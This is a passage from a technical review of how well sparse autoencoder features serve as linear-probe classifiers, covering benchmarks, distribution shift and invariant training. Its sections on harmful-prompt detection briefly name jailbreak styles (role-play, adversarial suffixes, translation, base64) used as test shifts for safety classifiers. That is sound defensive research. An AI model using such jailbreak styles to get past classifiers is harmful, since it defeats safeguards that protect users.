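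Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool for exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The tool ranks SAE features by how often the model makes a chosen mistake on the texts that activate them. For example, a user can look for what science articles mislabelled as business have in common. Five doctoral students tried it and generally liked it, though some doubted the quality of the SAE's features.

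### Favourable results and their baselines

The most favourable results come from studies that pool over tokens. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each feature's maximum over the text slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. Their baseline also took the maximum over the text, but for each entry of the raw activation vector, which probably weakened it because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own.

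Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets. Against a last-token baseline, last-token SAE probes won 2.2 percent of the time and max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6 percent. They then gave the baseline a way to use the whole text as well:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{t'} e^{x_{t'} \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is an ordinary linear probe. When the baseline could also use this kind of probe, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weaker baseline.

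Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found larger gains. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic messages. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens and set the result to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained logistic regression on these values for all features, without selecting a subset. They measured performance by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes. Classifiers trained on SAE features generally scored above 0.8, with middle layers slightly better than early or late ones. They often beat both a word-count classifier and a probe on the last token's raw activations.

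Gallifant and colleagues used toxicity data in several languages to measure transfer. A classifier trained on English messages scored 15 to 20 percent lower on other languages than one trained on each language's own messages. The English-trained classifier must therefore have used some features that respond to toxicity in more than one language and some that don't. The full set of features scored between 0.85 and 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small selected set. But the full set was less consistent across languages and layers, and they suggest a small set when stability matters more than the highest score.

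Their neural baseline used only the last token, while the SAE features came from the whole text. Some of the gain could therefore come from pooling, as it did in the 60-dataset comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the two studies also differ in the features they select, the classifier and the baseline. Converting activations to ones and zeros is unlikely to explain the gain, since it made the results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on their pooled features.

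In a smaller comparison on eight text-classification datasets, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that probes on TopK SAE codes and probes on raw activations both averaged 92.21 percent accuracy. A classical sparse coding method, which learns its own dictionary and searches for the best code separately for each input, averaged 92.38 percent. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that the SAE's training or its one-pass encoder loses something that a sparse code could keep.

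### Probing as a test of the SAE

Researchers also use probes to compare SAEs with one another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) runs eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. In its *sparse probing* test, the probe uses only the one, two or five features whose average activation differs most between the classes. Most of the paper's analysis uses one feature, and a high score then means that the SAE has put a concept named in advance, such as positive sentiment, into a single feature.

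The baseline in this test, a probe on the same number of entries of the raw activation vector, scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Every SAE scored much higher, but this baseline is far weaker than a probe on the whole vector. Karvonen and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic and acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. The SAEs' scores varied little across types, widths and levels of sparsity. ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features had the best single-feature scores, although ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction.

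Two other tests in the suite set chosen features to zero. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example from training data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are removed. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features most important for one class and checks whether this damages the probe for that class without affecting the others.

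Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, to find how large a difference between two SAEs must be for one run on each to detect it reliably.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
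| Sparse probing, original five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The version in the first row uses the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, which SAEBench adopted after publication. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

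Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, both the spurious-correlation and the targeted-perturbation scores fell as training continued, so by these measures an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, to measure how closely each dictionary matched those directions. With ten features switched off, scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the match (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal did better at that setting, but a hand-built SAE with the exact true directions still scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and the match was −0.64. He recommends dropping both tests.

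Sparse probing was the most reliable. Its correlation with the match was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to learn, and much weaker or negative for concepts they had no room for. But it could barely distinguish similar SAEs. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing detected a small real difference when the probes used one or five features. When they used 16, a different variant scored best for each of the three starts.

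Part of the difficulty is that probes can classify almost perfectly even when the SAE's features only roughly match the true ones. On the artificial data, 16-feature probes for single concepts were more than 99 percent accurate on almost every SAE, while the match between the dictionaries and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar insensitivity in real language models. Many models produce *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens. Because of them, a single direction can account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variation in a middle layer.

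A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different combinations of features, and different training runs learn different combinations. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run. The direction also inflates reconstruction scores. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but only two thirds of the variation outside this direction.

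Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the error outside that direction fell by 34 percent.

They then tested whether the repaired SAEs were better for classification. The four datasets were SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (the topics of news articles), Amazon Polarity (positive or negative product reviews) and Emotion (the emotion in a short message). The probes used the features whose firing carried the most information about the label, averaged over the first 64 tokens. The table gives the ordinary SAEs' average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent.

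| Model | Raw activations | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | 20 features, last token only | 20 random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 63.5 | 47.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.9 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.4 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 47.1 |

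The repair made the important features of the affected models much more reproducible and greatly improved the reconstructions for Qwen, but it changed the probes' average accuracy with 20 features by less than one point in each of the eight models tested. Qwen's gain of 0.38 points was too small to rule out chance.

The choice of tokens mattered far more. Across the eight models, averaging over tokens was 8 to 18 points more accurate than using only the last token, though the text lengths differed slightly between the two conditions. Raw activations averaged in the same way beat 100 SAE features by 1 to 4 points and 20 features by 5 to 7. A few SAE features hold most of the relevant information, since 20 chosen features did far better than 20 random ones. But the experiment provides no evidence that the features are better than the activations they come from.

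Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. With 20 features from the SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the probes were about 91 percent accurate on SST-2 and 90 percent on Amazon Polarity, but 79 percent on AG News and 59 percent on Emotion. A few features are nearly enough to classify sentiment but not to sort text into finer categories, a difference the average does not show.

### Reading a probe score as evidence of invariance

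A probe score combines invariance with selectivity. Take a feature that is simply on or off, and suppose that it fires on a share $p$ of the positive texts and a share $q$ of the negative ones. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q).$$

A feature can score 0.85 by firing on 70 percent of the positive texts and none of the negative ones, or by firing on all of the positive texts and 30 percent of the negative ones. Only the second feature is fully invariant over the test texts. A feature that fires on every text scores 0.5, which is chance level.

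A score near 1 is more informative. An AUC of 0.99 requires $p$ to be at least 0.98, so the feature must fire on nearly all the positive texts, however much they differ. In the 113-dataset study, a single feature reached an AUC of 0.989 at recognising places in Italy. Feature strengths vary in practice, so the formula applies only approximately, but the feature evidently responds similarly to many different names.

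This inference works only for single features. A probe with 128 features can reach the same score by adding up narrow detectors that each cover a few names, like the slant-specific detectors of 7s. Feature absorption, which makes a general feature fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, should also lower the score of a one-feature probe more than the score of a larger probe.

A high score also does not show what the feature responds to. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that identified AG News topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by text length. The same feature perfectly separated short texts from long ones in another dataset. It would give the same result after any rewording that kept the length the same, but that would not make it a detector of sports news.

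Most importantly, the training and test texts usually come from the same source. Any variation in the test texts is also present in training, so the probe can learn to work around it, as it can in NORB, where the training and test photographs show toys from the same angles. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text holds back known combinations of concepts for testing, so sparse probing cannot show whether a code generalizes to new combinations.

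## Classification when the test data differ from the training data

A probe can learn to cancel nuisance variation only if its training data contain that variation. Under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the test data, the test data may vary in ways the training data did not. For example, a probe trained to detect complaints in English messages can succeed on French ones only if the features it chose in English also respond to complaints in French.

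### What a shift tests

A change $g$ in the input $x$ moves a linear probe's score $s$ by

$$s(gx) - s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl[z_i(gx) - z_i(x)\bigr].$$

If every feature with a non-zero weight is invariant to an alteration $g$ of the input, the probe's score doesn't change, so its decision stays the same. A change in a feature is more likely to flip the decision when that feature has a large weight.

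Accuracy can also fall when every feature is invariant. Suppose that all the harmful prompts in a training set are instructions and many of the harmless ones are questions. A feature for questions then helps the probe classify the training prompts. Even if this feature responds to questions however people word them, it may cause errors when the test data include harmful requests phrased as questions. Accuracy on shifted data therefore depends on which features the probe uses as well as how stable they are.

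Supporters of SAEs expected them to help classifiers work on data that differ from the training data. They argued that if an SAE's features approximate the ones the model itself uses, a probe limited to a few of them should capture only the concepts that matter most for the task, and those concepts should still matter on new data. A *dense probe*, a linear probe on the raw activations, has thousands of weights, so it can more easily pick up subtle accidental cues in the training data.

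### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who held this view, tested it by detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even when a *jailbreak* (text added to trick a model into complying) had succeeded.

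They changed the sources of the prompts, the jailbreaks and the harmless tasks between training and testing:

| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), harmless prompts that look toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | four, including role-play and an adversarial suffix | two others |
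| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

The jailbreaks test invariance because they change the text but not the label. The harmless tasks test selectivity because they keep the harmful words, but the user no longer wants anything harmful. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 shifted test prompts.

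The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training set and were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the shifted prompts. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

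One possible reason the SAEs performed worse than the dense probe was that they were unsuited to chat. Google had trained the original SAEs on the chat model's activations, but using web-style text formatted as user prompts rather than real conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about equally well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

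A further experiment shows that part of the problem lies in the SAE and not in the selection of features. The team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. Because the decoder is linear, such a probe can use every feature:

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(v \cdot d_i).$$

The table gives the amount by which its score fell short of a probe on the original activations.

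| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on shifted prompts as on familiar ones. The information the SAE discards hardly matters on familiar prompts, where other cues can replace it, but matters much more when those cues change.

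Two aspects of the comparison made it hard for the SAE probes to beat the dense probe. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could at best match it. The team had also used SAE features to clean the data. A feature that fired on question marks was among the best at separating the two training sources, because only Alpaca contained questions. After the team removed such differences in formatting, the dense probe could no longer rely on them. The team acknowledged that this favoured the dense probe, though they thought they could have found the same faults in the data by simpler means.

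### Whether the result counts against SAEs

Smith and colleagues concluded that their SAEs had not found the concepts needed for an important task. This result and negative results from other groups led them to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring data and investigating puzzling model behaviour, but unlikely to transform interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

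They suggested four explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may represent the right concepts badly, or lack some of them altogether. Or it may represent accidental cues just as cleanly as meaningful ones, so that making a probe sparse does not favor the meaningful ones. They guessed that several of these were true, and said they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on shifted data.

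Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. He expected that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features. In his view, that result would show a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

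Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A small shortfall would not have worried him, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks is right that a perfect set of features does not guarantee a simple rule for a given label. His argument fits the results for sparse probes but not the result for reconstructions, because a probe on the reconstruction doesn't have to rely on a few concepts and still lost accuracy on shifted prompts. The reconstruction result is therefore evidence about these SAEs in particular.

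Marks also thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this in which a language model chose the features, and it helped little under their covariate shifts.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Harmful intent may be an awkward concept, because people disagree about what is harmful. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose *answerability*, which means whether a question can be answered from the information available. They took about 131,000 SAE features at each of two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. On 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, they searched for single features that separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They then tested the features and dense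 probes on four other datasets:

- IDK has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has passages with yes-or-no questions.
- The equations dataset gives values for some variables and asks for a result, which may involve a variable with no value.
- The celebrity dataset asks for the age of a person, who is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name.

On SQuAD itself, the best features at the later layer were about 80 percent accurate and the dense probes about 90 percent. Results on the other datasets varied. Several features and the dense probe did well on the equations, and a few features matched the dense probe on IDK. Some features did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but the features did badly on BoolQ.

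The dense probes were unstable too. Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD, and the resulting probes pointed in very similar directions but varied widely in accuracy on the other datasets. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD often made transfer considerably worse for both methods, probably because BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example.

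When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80 percent, but searching on SQuAD often missed the features that worked on the other datasets. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

The main results used each feature's score before the threshold that makes the code sparse. That score is a linear function of the activation vector, so a probe on one such feature is a linear probe limited to a fixed list of 131,000 directions. This explains why it did worse on SQuAD than the dense probe, which could use any direction. The researchers repeated the tests with the sparse activations and reached the same overall conclusion, although fewer features were useful because many were inactive.

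These results are weaker evidence about invariance than they first appear. The study's one clear nuisance change, five rewordings of the instructions around each SQuAD question, made little difference to either kind of probe. Moving from SQuAD to celebrities changes the concept as well as the inputs. A feature that detects whether a passage contains the answer should respond the same way to a famous actor and an invented person, because neither passage states an age, but the correct label for the celebrity questions depends on what the model already knows.

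### Translated and misspelled prompts

The most favourable result on language came earlier, in a short 2024 research note from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other sets. To create a strong shift, one synthetic set was translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and some prompts were encoded in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. On this set, the classifier trained on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

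One example comes close to testing invariance directly. When the researchers rewrote a prompt about the long-term complications of pneumonia in text-message spelling, the raw-activation classifier changed its decision, but the SAE classifier still labeled the prompt harmless.

The advantage depended on three choices. The researchers gave the SAE extra biology text during training, which improved the classifier on every test set except the one with human-written prompts. They took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token. They also used the tags that mark speakers in a conversation consistently in the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier.

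On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better than features, and the last token did better than maxima over tokens. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the maxima might overfit, since they give a classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does. They also found that their classifier had learned an accidental cue from the synthetic prompts, even though the features were stable under translation. The classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as a word count, as a sign of harmlessness.

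### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Data can also shift when known concepts appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this with artificial activations. Their smallest example has three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. Only the test data combine concepts 1 and 3. The probe has to tell whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

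A dense probe can classify every training example correctly and then fail on the test data. Suppose the model stores the three concepts in two dimensions, along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. When concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the first coordinate equals the strength of concept 1. When concepts 2 and 3 occur together, the first coordinate is never above zero. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 is therefore always correct in these two cases.

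Now let concepts 1 and 3 both have a strength of 0.9. The activation vector is

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.9\,(-0.6, -0.8) = (0.36, -0.72).$$

The first coordinate is 0.36 because concept 3 partly cancels concept 1, which never happened in the training data. The probe therefore misses concept 1, even though that concept is strongly active.

An encoder that takes the inner product of this vector with each of the three directions gets 0.36, $-0.72$ and 0.36. It selects the right two features but makes both far too weak, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the first feature fails in the same way. A trained encoder can compensate for interference between concepts, but it learns to do so from the combinations in its training data. *Per-input sparse inference* searches separately for each input for a few strengths that rebuild the vector, so the search doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. If strengths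 can't be negative, the only way to rebuild $(0.36, -0.72)$ from two of these directions is to give concepts 1 and 3 a strength of 0.9 each.

The accuracy of a classifier on per-input codes depends on having the right dictionary, which is the hard part to learn. With the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary that a classical algorithm had learned from the data, it was 92 percent accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for the dense probe. With many more concepts, the learned dictionary became poor and the classifier was less accurate than the dense probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the dense probe at any size, even when the SAEs were given more training data.

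The experiments explain how a sparse code could in principle generalise better than a dense probe, but they assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. With real activations, the researchers could test the methods only on data of the same kind as the training data. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the per-input method averaged 95.79 percent over eight datasets, compared with 95.62 percent for the dense probe and 94.63 percent for the TopK SAE.

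### Sketches, paintings and microscope slides

Image datasets can be used to test classifiers on the same categories in a different style. Olson and colleagues trained their classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on newly collected photographs, pencil sketches, photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original vectors and, after the arrow, on SAE features.

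| Network | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.00 → 75.46 | 62.18 → 63.38 | 58.19 → 61.83 | 75.15 → 66.31 |
| CLIP | 70.16 → 72.54 | 53.50 → 53.83 | 42.07 → 39.56 | 57.54 → 55.77 |
| ResNet | 68.61 → 66.38 | 28.75 → 25.37 | 5.00 → 2.61 | 27.34 → 23.21 |

On shifted images, SAE features beat the original vectors in only five of the twelve comparisons, and their average over the four shifted sets was lower than the original vectors' average for all three networks. Olson and colleagues nevertheless describe the SAE features as better on these images, except for ResNet. CLIP's SAE features led by 2.2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and kept that lead on new photographs, but the lead almost disappeared on sketches, and they trailed on the other two sets. If the features had been less sensitive to style than the original vectors, their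 lead should have grown with the shift.

Features that respond to nuisance variation can still be useful if a classifier can identify and ignore them. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried this with microscope images of prostate cancer, which vary with the scanner and tissue preparation even when the disease is the same. Using images of the same tissue samples from two scanners, they trained an SAE on the output of a pathology image network. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the SAE features, and set the features with the largest weights to zero because these best revealed the scanner. Finally, they trained a classifier on images from one scanner to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years.

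Masking these features improved predictions across scanners and preparations. So some of the SAE's features varied with the scanner, but some of the scanner information was in separate features from the medical information. Witte and colleagues call the separation partial. They tried masking between 2 and 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and the best number differed between the two familiar scanners and four unfamiliar preparations. Ranzato and colleagues built their separation of "what" from "where" into the network, whereas Witte and colleagues found theirs afterwards, using scanner labels.

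### Using the shift as a signal

Some researchers use changes in the sparse code to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is valuable because image classifiers often give confident answers to images unlike any they were trained on. In 2026 Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of networks that classify ImageNet photographs. For each category $c$ and layer $l$, they stored the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images. A new image gets the score

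$$s_l = \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{c,l}\|},$$

where $z_l$ is its code and $c$ is the category that the network predicts. The score is close to 1 when the image activates the usual features for that category in the usual proportions. A low average over the layers marks the image as unfamiliar.

They first tested their method on images that belong to none of the ImageNet categories, such as handwritten digits and medical scans. On a vision transformer, it had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. On a ResNet-50, the difference was only 0.896 to 0.893. The method was weakest on images that closely resemble the ImageNet categories, where its AUC on the ResNet-50 was 0.643, compared with 0.725 for the best existing method.

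In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK SAE on the whole-image vectors of a vision transformer and took, for each ImageNet category, the 5 percent of features with the highest average activation. These sets hardly overlapped, except between related categories such as breeds of cat. When the network misclassified an unfamiliar plant photograph as a plant pot, the plant-pot features fired more weakly and more evenly than on real plant pots. The features were fairly stable across ordinary photographs of a category, which is a form of invariance, but they also responded to images outside it.

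Success at detecting unfamiliar images is evidence that a code is sensitive to changes in the input rather than invariant to them. Karmacharya and colleagues' method also detected images of known categories that had been blurred, otherwise corrupted, or redrawn in an artistic style. The correct category hadn't changed in these images, so a fully invariant code would have made them undetectable. A classifier may still label them correctly if the features that change have small weights.

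In a two-dimensional map of the codes, corrupted images formed separate groups by type of corruption at earlier layers but mostly overlapped with ordinary photographs at the last layer. An SAE at the last layer would therefore look more invariant to corruption than one trained the same way at an earlier layer. This fits the idea that the underlying network supplies much of the invariance.

### Why the results disagree

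The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of shift. SAE features did well when a prompt's form changed but its meaning stayed the same, as in Bricken and colleagues' translations. They did worse when the test data also included new tasks or new accidental cues, as with the jailbreaks and the answerability datasets. But features did not always transfer well between languages. Gallifant and colleagues found only partial transfer of toxicity detection, and Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature failed on French. A broad property such as toxicity or danger has many more chances than a single phrase to activate a feature that works in several languages.

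The effect of pooling varies. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt produced the advantage that Bricken and colleagues reported on synthetic data, but it lowered accuracy on human-written prompts. Smith and colleagues gained little from it, probably because the model already gathers information about harm at the token that ends the user's turn. The answerability study used only the last token, so it could have missed features that fired earlier in the text.

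The strength of the baseline also matters. The raw-activation classifier in the Anthropic note scored 0.90 on translated prompts, which left room for improvement, while the DeepMind dense probe scored 0.999. Bricken and colleagues mentioned pooling with learned attention weights as a possible improvement but reported no results. On unshifted data, such a baseline removed more than half of the apparent advantage of max-pooled SAE probes.

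The data used to train the SAE had the most consistent effect. Training on biology text helped in the Anthropic note, and training on conversations halved the gap at DeepMind. Olson and colleagues trained their SAEs only on ImageNet photographs, which may be why their DINOv2 SAE lost nearly nine points on art, even though DINOv2 itself did as well on art as on new photographs. Changing the SAE's training objective can also help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports AUC gains averaging 1.48 percent on a small Pythia model and 2.4 percent on Gemma 2 2B across the eight shifted datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

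## Training sparse autoencoders to be invariant

The most direct way to test whether invariance itself helps a classifier is to train SAEs to be invariant. Erdogan and Lucic did this with rotated and flipped images, and others have tried related training objectives on text and video.

### One object, four features

Suppose a network represents an upright cup by the activation vector $(1, 0)$, and the same cup after a quarter, half and three-quarter turn by $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Feature activations in most SAEs cannot be negative, so an ordinary SAE that uses one feature per image needs four dictionary elements for the cup. A hundred kinds of object would need four hundred. Erdogan and Lucic argue that an SAE with too few features learns elements that match none of the objects, while one with enough features learns elements that overlap and interfere with one another.

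They assume instead that a rotation changes the dictionary elements and leaves their strengths alone:

$$\psi(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,d_i$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the network's activation vector for image $x$, $g$ is a rotation, and $\rho(g)$ is a matrix that turns the activations for $x$ into the activations for the rotated image. In the cup example, a quarter turn corresponds to the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and the single element $(1, 0)$ with strength 1 covers all four orientations.

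The encoder then has to produce the same strength for all four vectors, which a single ReLU unit cannot do while remaining selective. The four vectors add up to zero, so the unit's weighted sum can be the same for each of them only if it is zero. The unit would then respond to a cup exactly as it does to an empty input. An encoder with an extra layer can detect each orientation separately and add up the responses, much like pooling in early image models. Erdogan and Lucic gave every SAE in their comparison a two-layer encoder, but the reason they gave was earlier evidence that more expressive encoders find more interpretable features.

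### Losses and a rotation matrix

For each image, one orientation serves as the *canonical* one. If $x$ is the canonical image, $gx$ a rotated copy, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the three losses they tried are:

- *Canonical:* $\|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(gx)))\|^2$. The SAE receives the rotated copy and has to reconstruct the activations of the canonical image.
- *Latent:* $\|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(x)))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|E(\psi(x)) - E(\psi(gx))\|^2$. The SAE reconstructs only canonical images and pays a penalty when the two codes differ.
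- *Output:* the same reconstruction term plus $\lambda\,\|D(E(\psi(x))) - D(E(\psi(gx)))\|^2$. The penalty applies to the reconstructions, so rotated copies also adjust the dictionary.

A constant code would satisfy both penalties, but the reconstruction term rules it out.

Because the codes no longer contain the orientation, every reconstruction comes out in the canonical position. To restore the rotation, Erdogan and Lucic train a separate matrix $M$ to minimise $\|\psi(g^p x) - M^p\psi(x)\|^2$, where $g$ is now a quarter turn and $p$ is the number of quarter turns. They use another matrix for flips.

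$M$ also gives a way to measure how invariant the underlying network already is. Setting $M$ to the identity matrix means assuming that rotation does not change the activations. The table shows the share of the variation in the activations of rotated images that each version explains ($R^2$).

| Network | Images | Identity matrix | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional autoencoder | shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 |
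| Small fully connected autoencoder | shapes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Galaxy network | galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Blood-cell network | blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Rotation hardly changes the vision transformer's activations, so an invariant SAE has little to correct, but it changes the convolutional autoencoder's activations almost completely. Invariant training improved classification more on the convolutional network than on the transformer, as expected if invariance caused the improvement.

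### Recovering known concepts

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the invariant SAEs on artificial 16-dimensional vectors, built from 8 to 32 known concepts that each had several rotated versions. The invariant SAEs reconstructed these vectors worse than ordinary SAEs did. But when there were more concepts than dimensions, the invariant SAEs' dictionary elements matched the true concepts better and their features detected the concepts more accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that ordinary SAEs learn elements that match no concept but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

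The artificial data favour the method because they follow its central assumption exactly. Even so, with 32 concepts and canonical versions chosen at random, a single feature detected its concept with an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the loss.

### Shapes in four positions

The next test used synthetic images with one of eight shapes in each quadrant, and 180 yes-or-no questions about them. Eight questions ask whether a given shape is present, 28 whether it is present in a given orientation, 32 whether it is in a given quadrant, and 112 ask about quadrant and orientation together. Only the answers to the first eight stay the same when the image rotates.

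For each question, Erdogan and Lucic selected the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, reconstructed the activations from those features alone, and trained boosted decision trees on the reconstructions. For the invariant SAEs, they applied $M$ to the reconstructions before training the trees. The table compares an ordinary SAE with one of the same width trained with the latent loss. Both keep eight features active, the images are rotated by quarter turns, and the F1 scores are averages over the three networks.

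| Question | Ordinary, 1 feature | Invariant, 1 feature | Ordinary, 16 features | Invariant, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Shape and quadrant | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On the questions about shape alone, the advantage shrank from 0.12 with one feature to 0.04 with 16. With more features, the classifier can combine several orientation-specific detectors, as the linear probe did with slanted 7s, so it depends less on any single feature being invariant.

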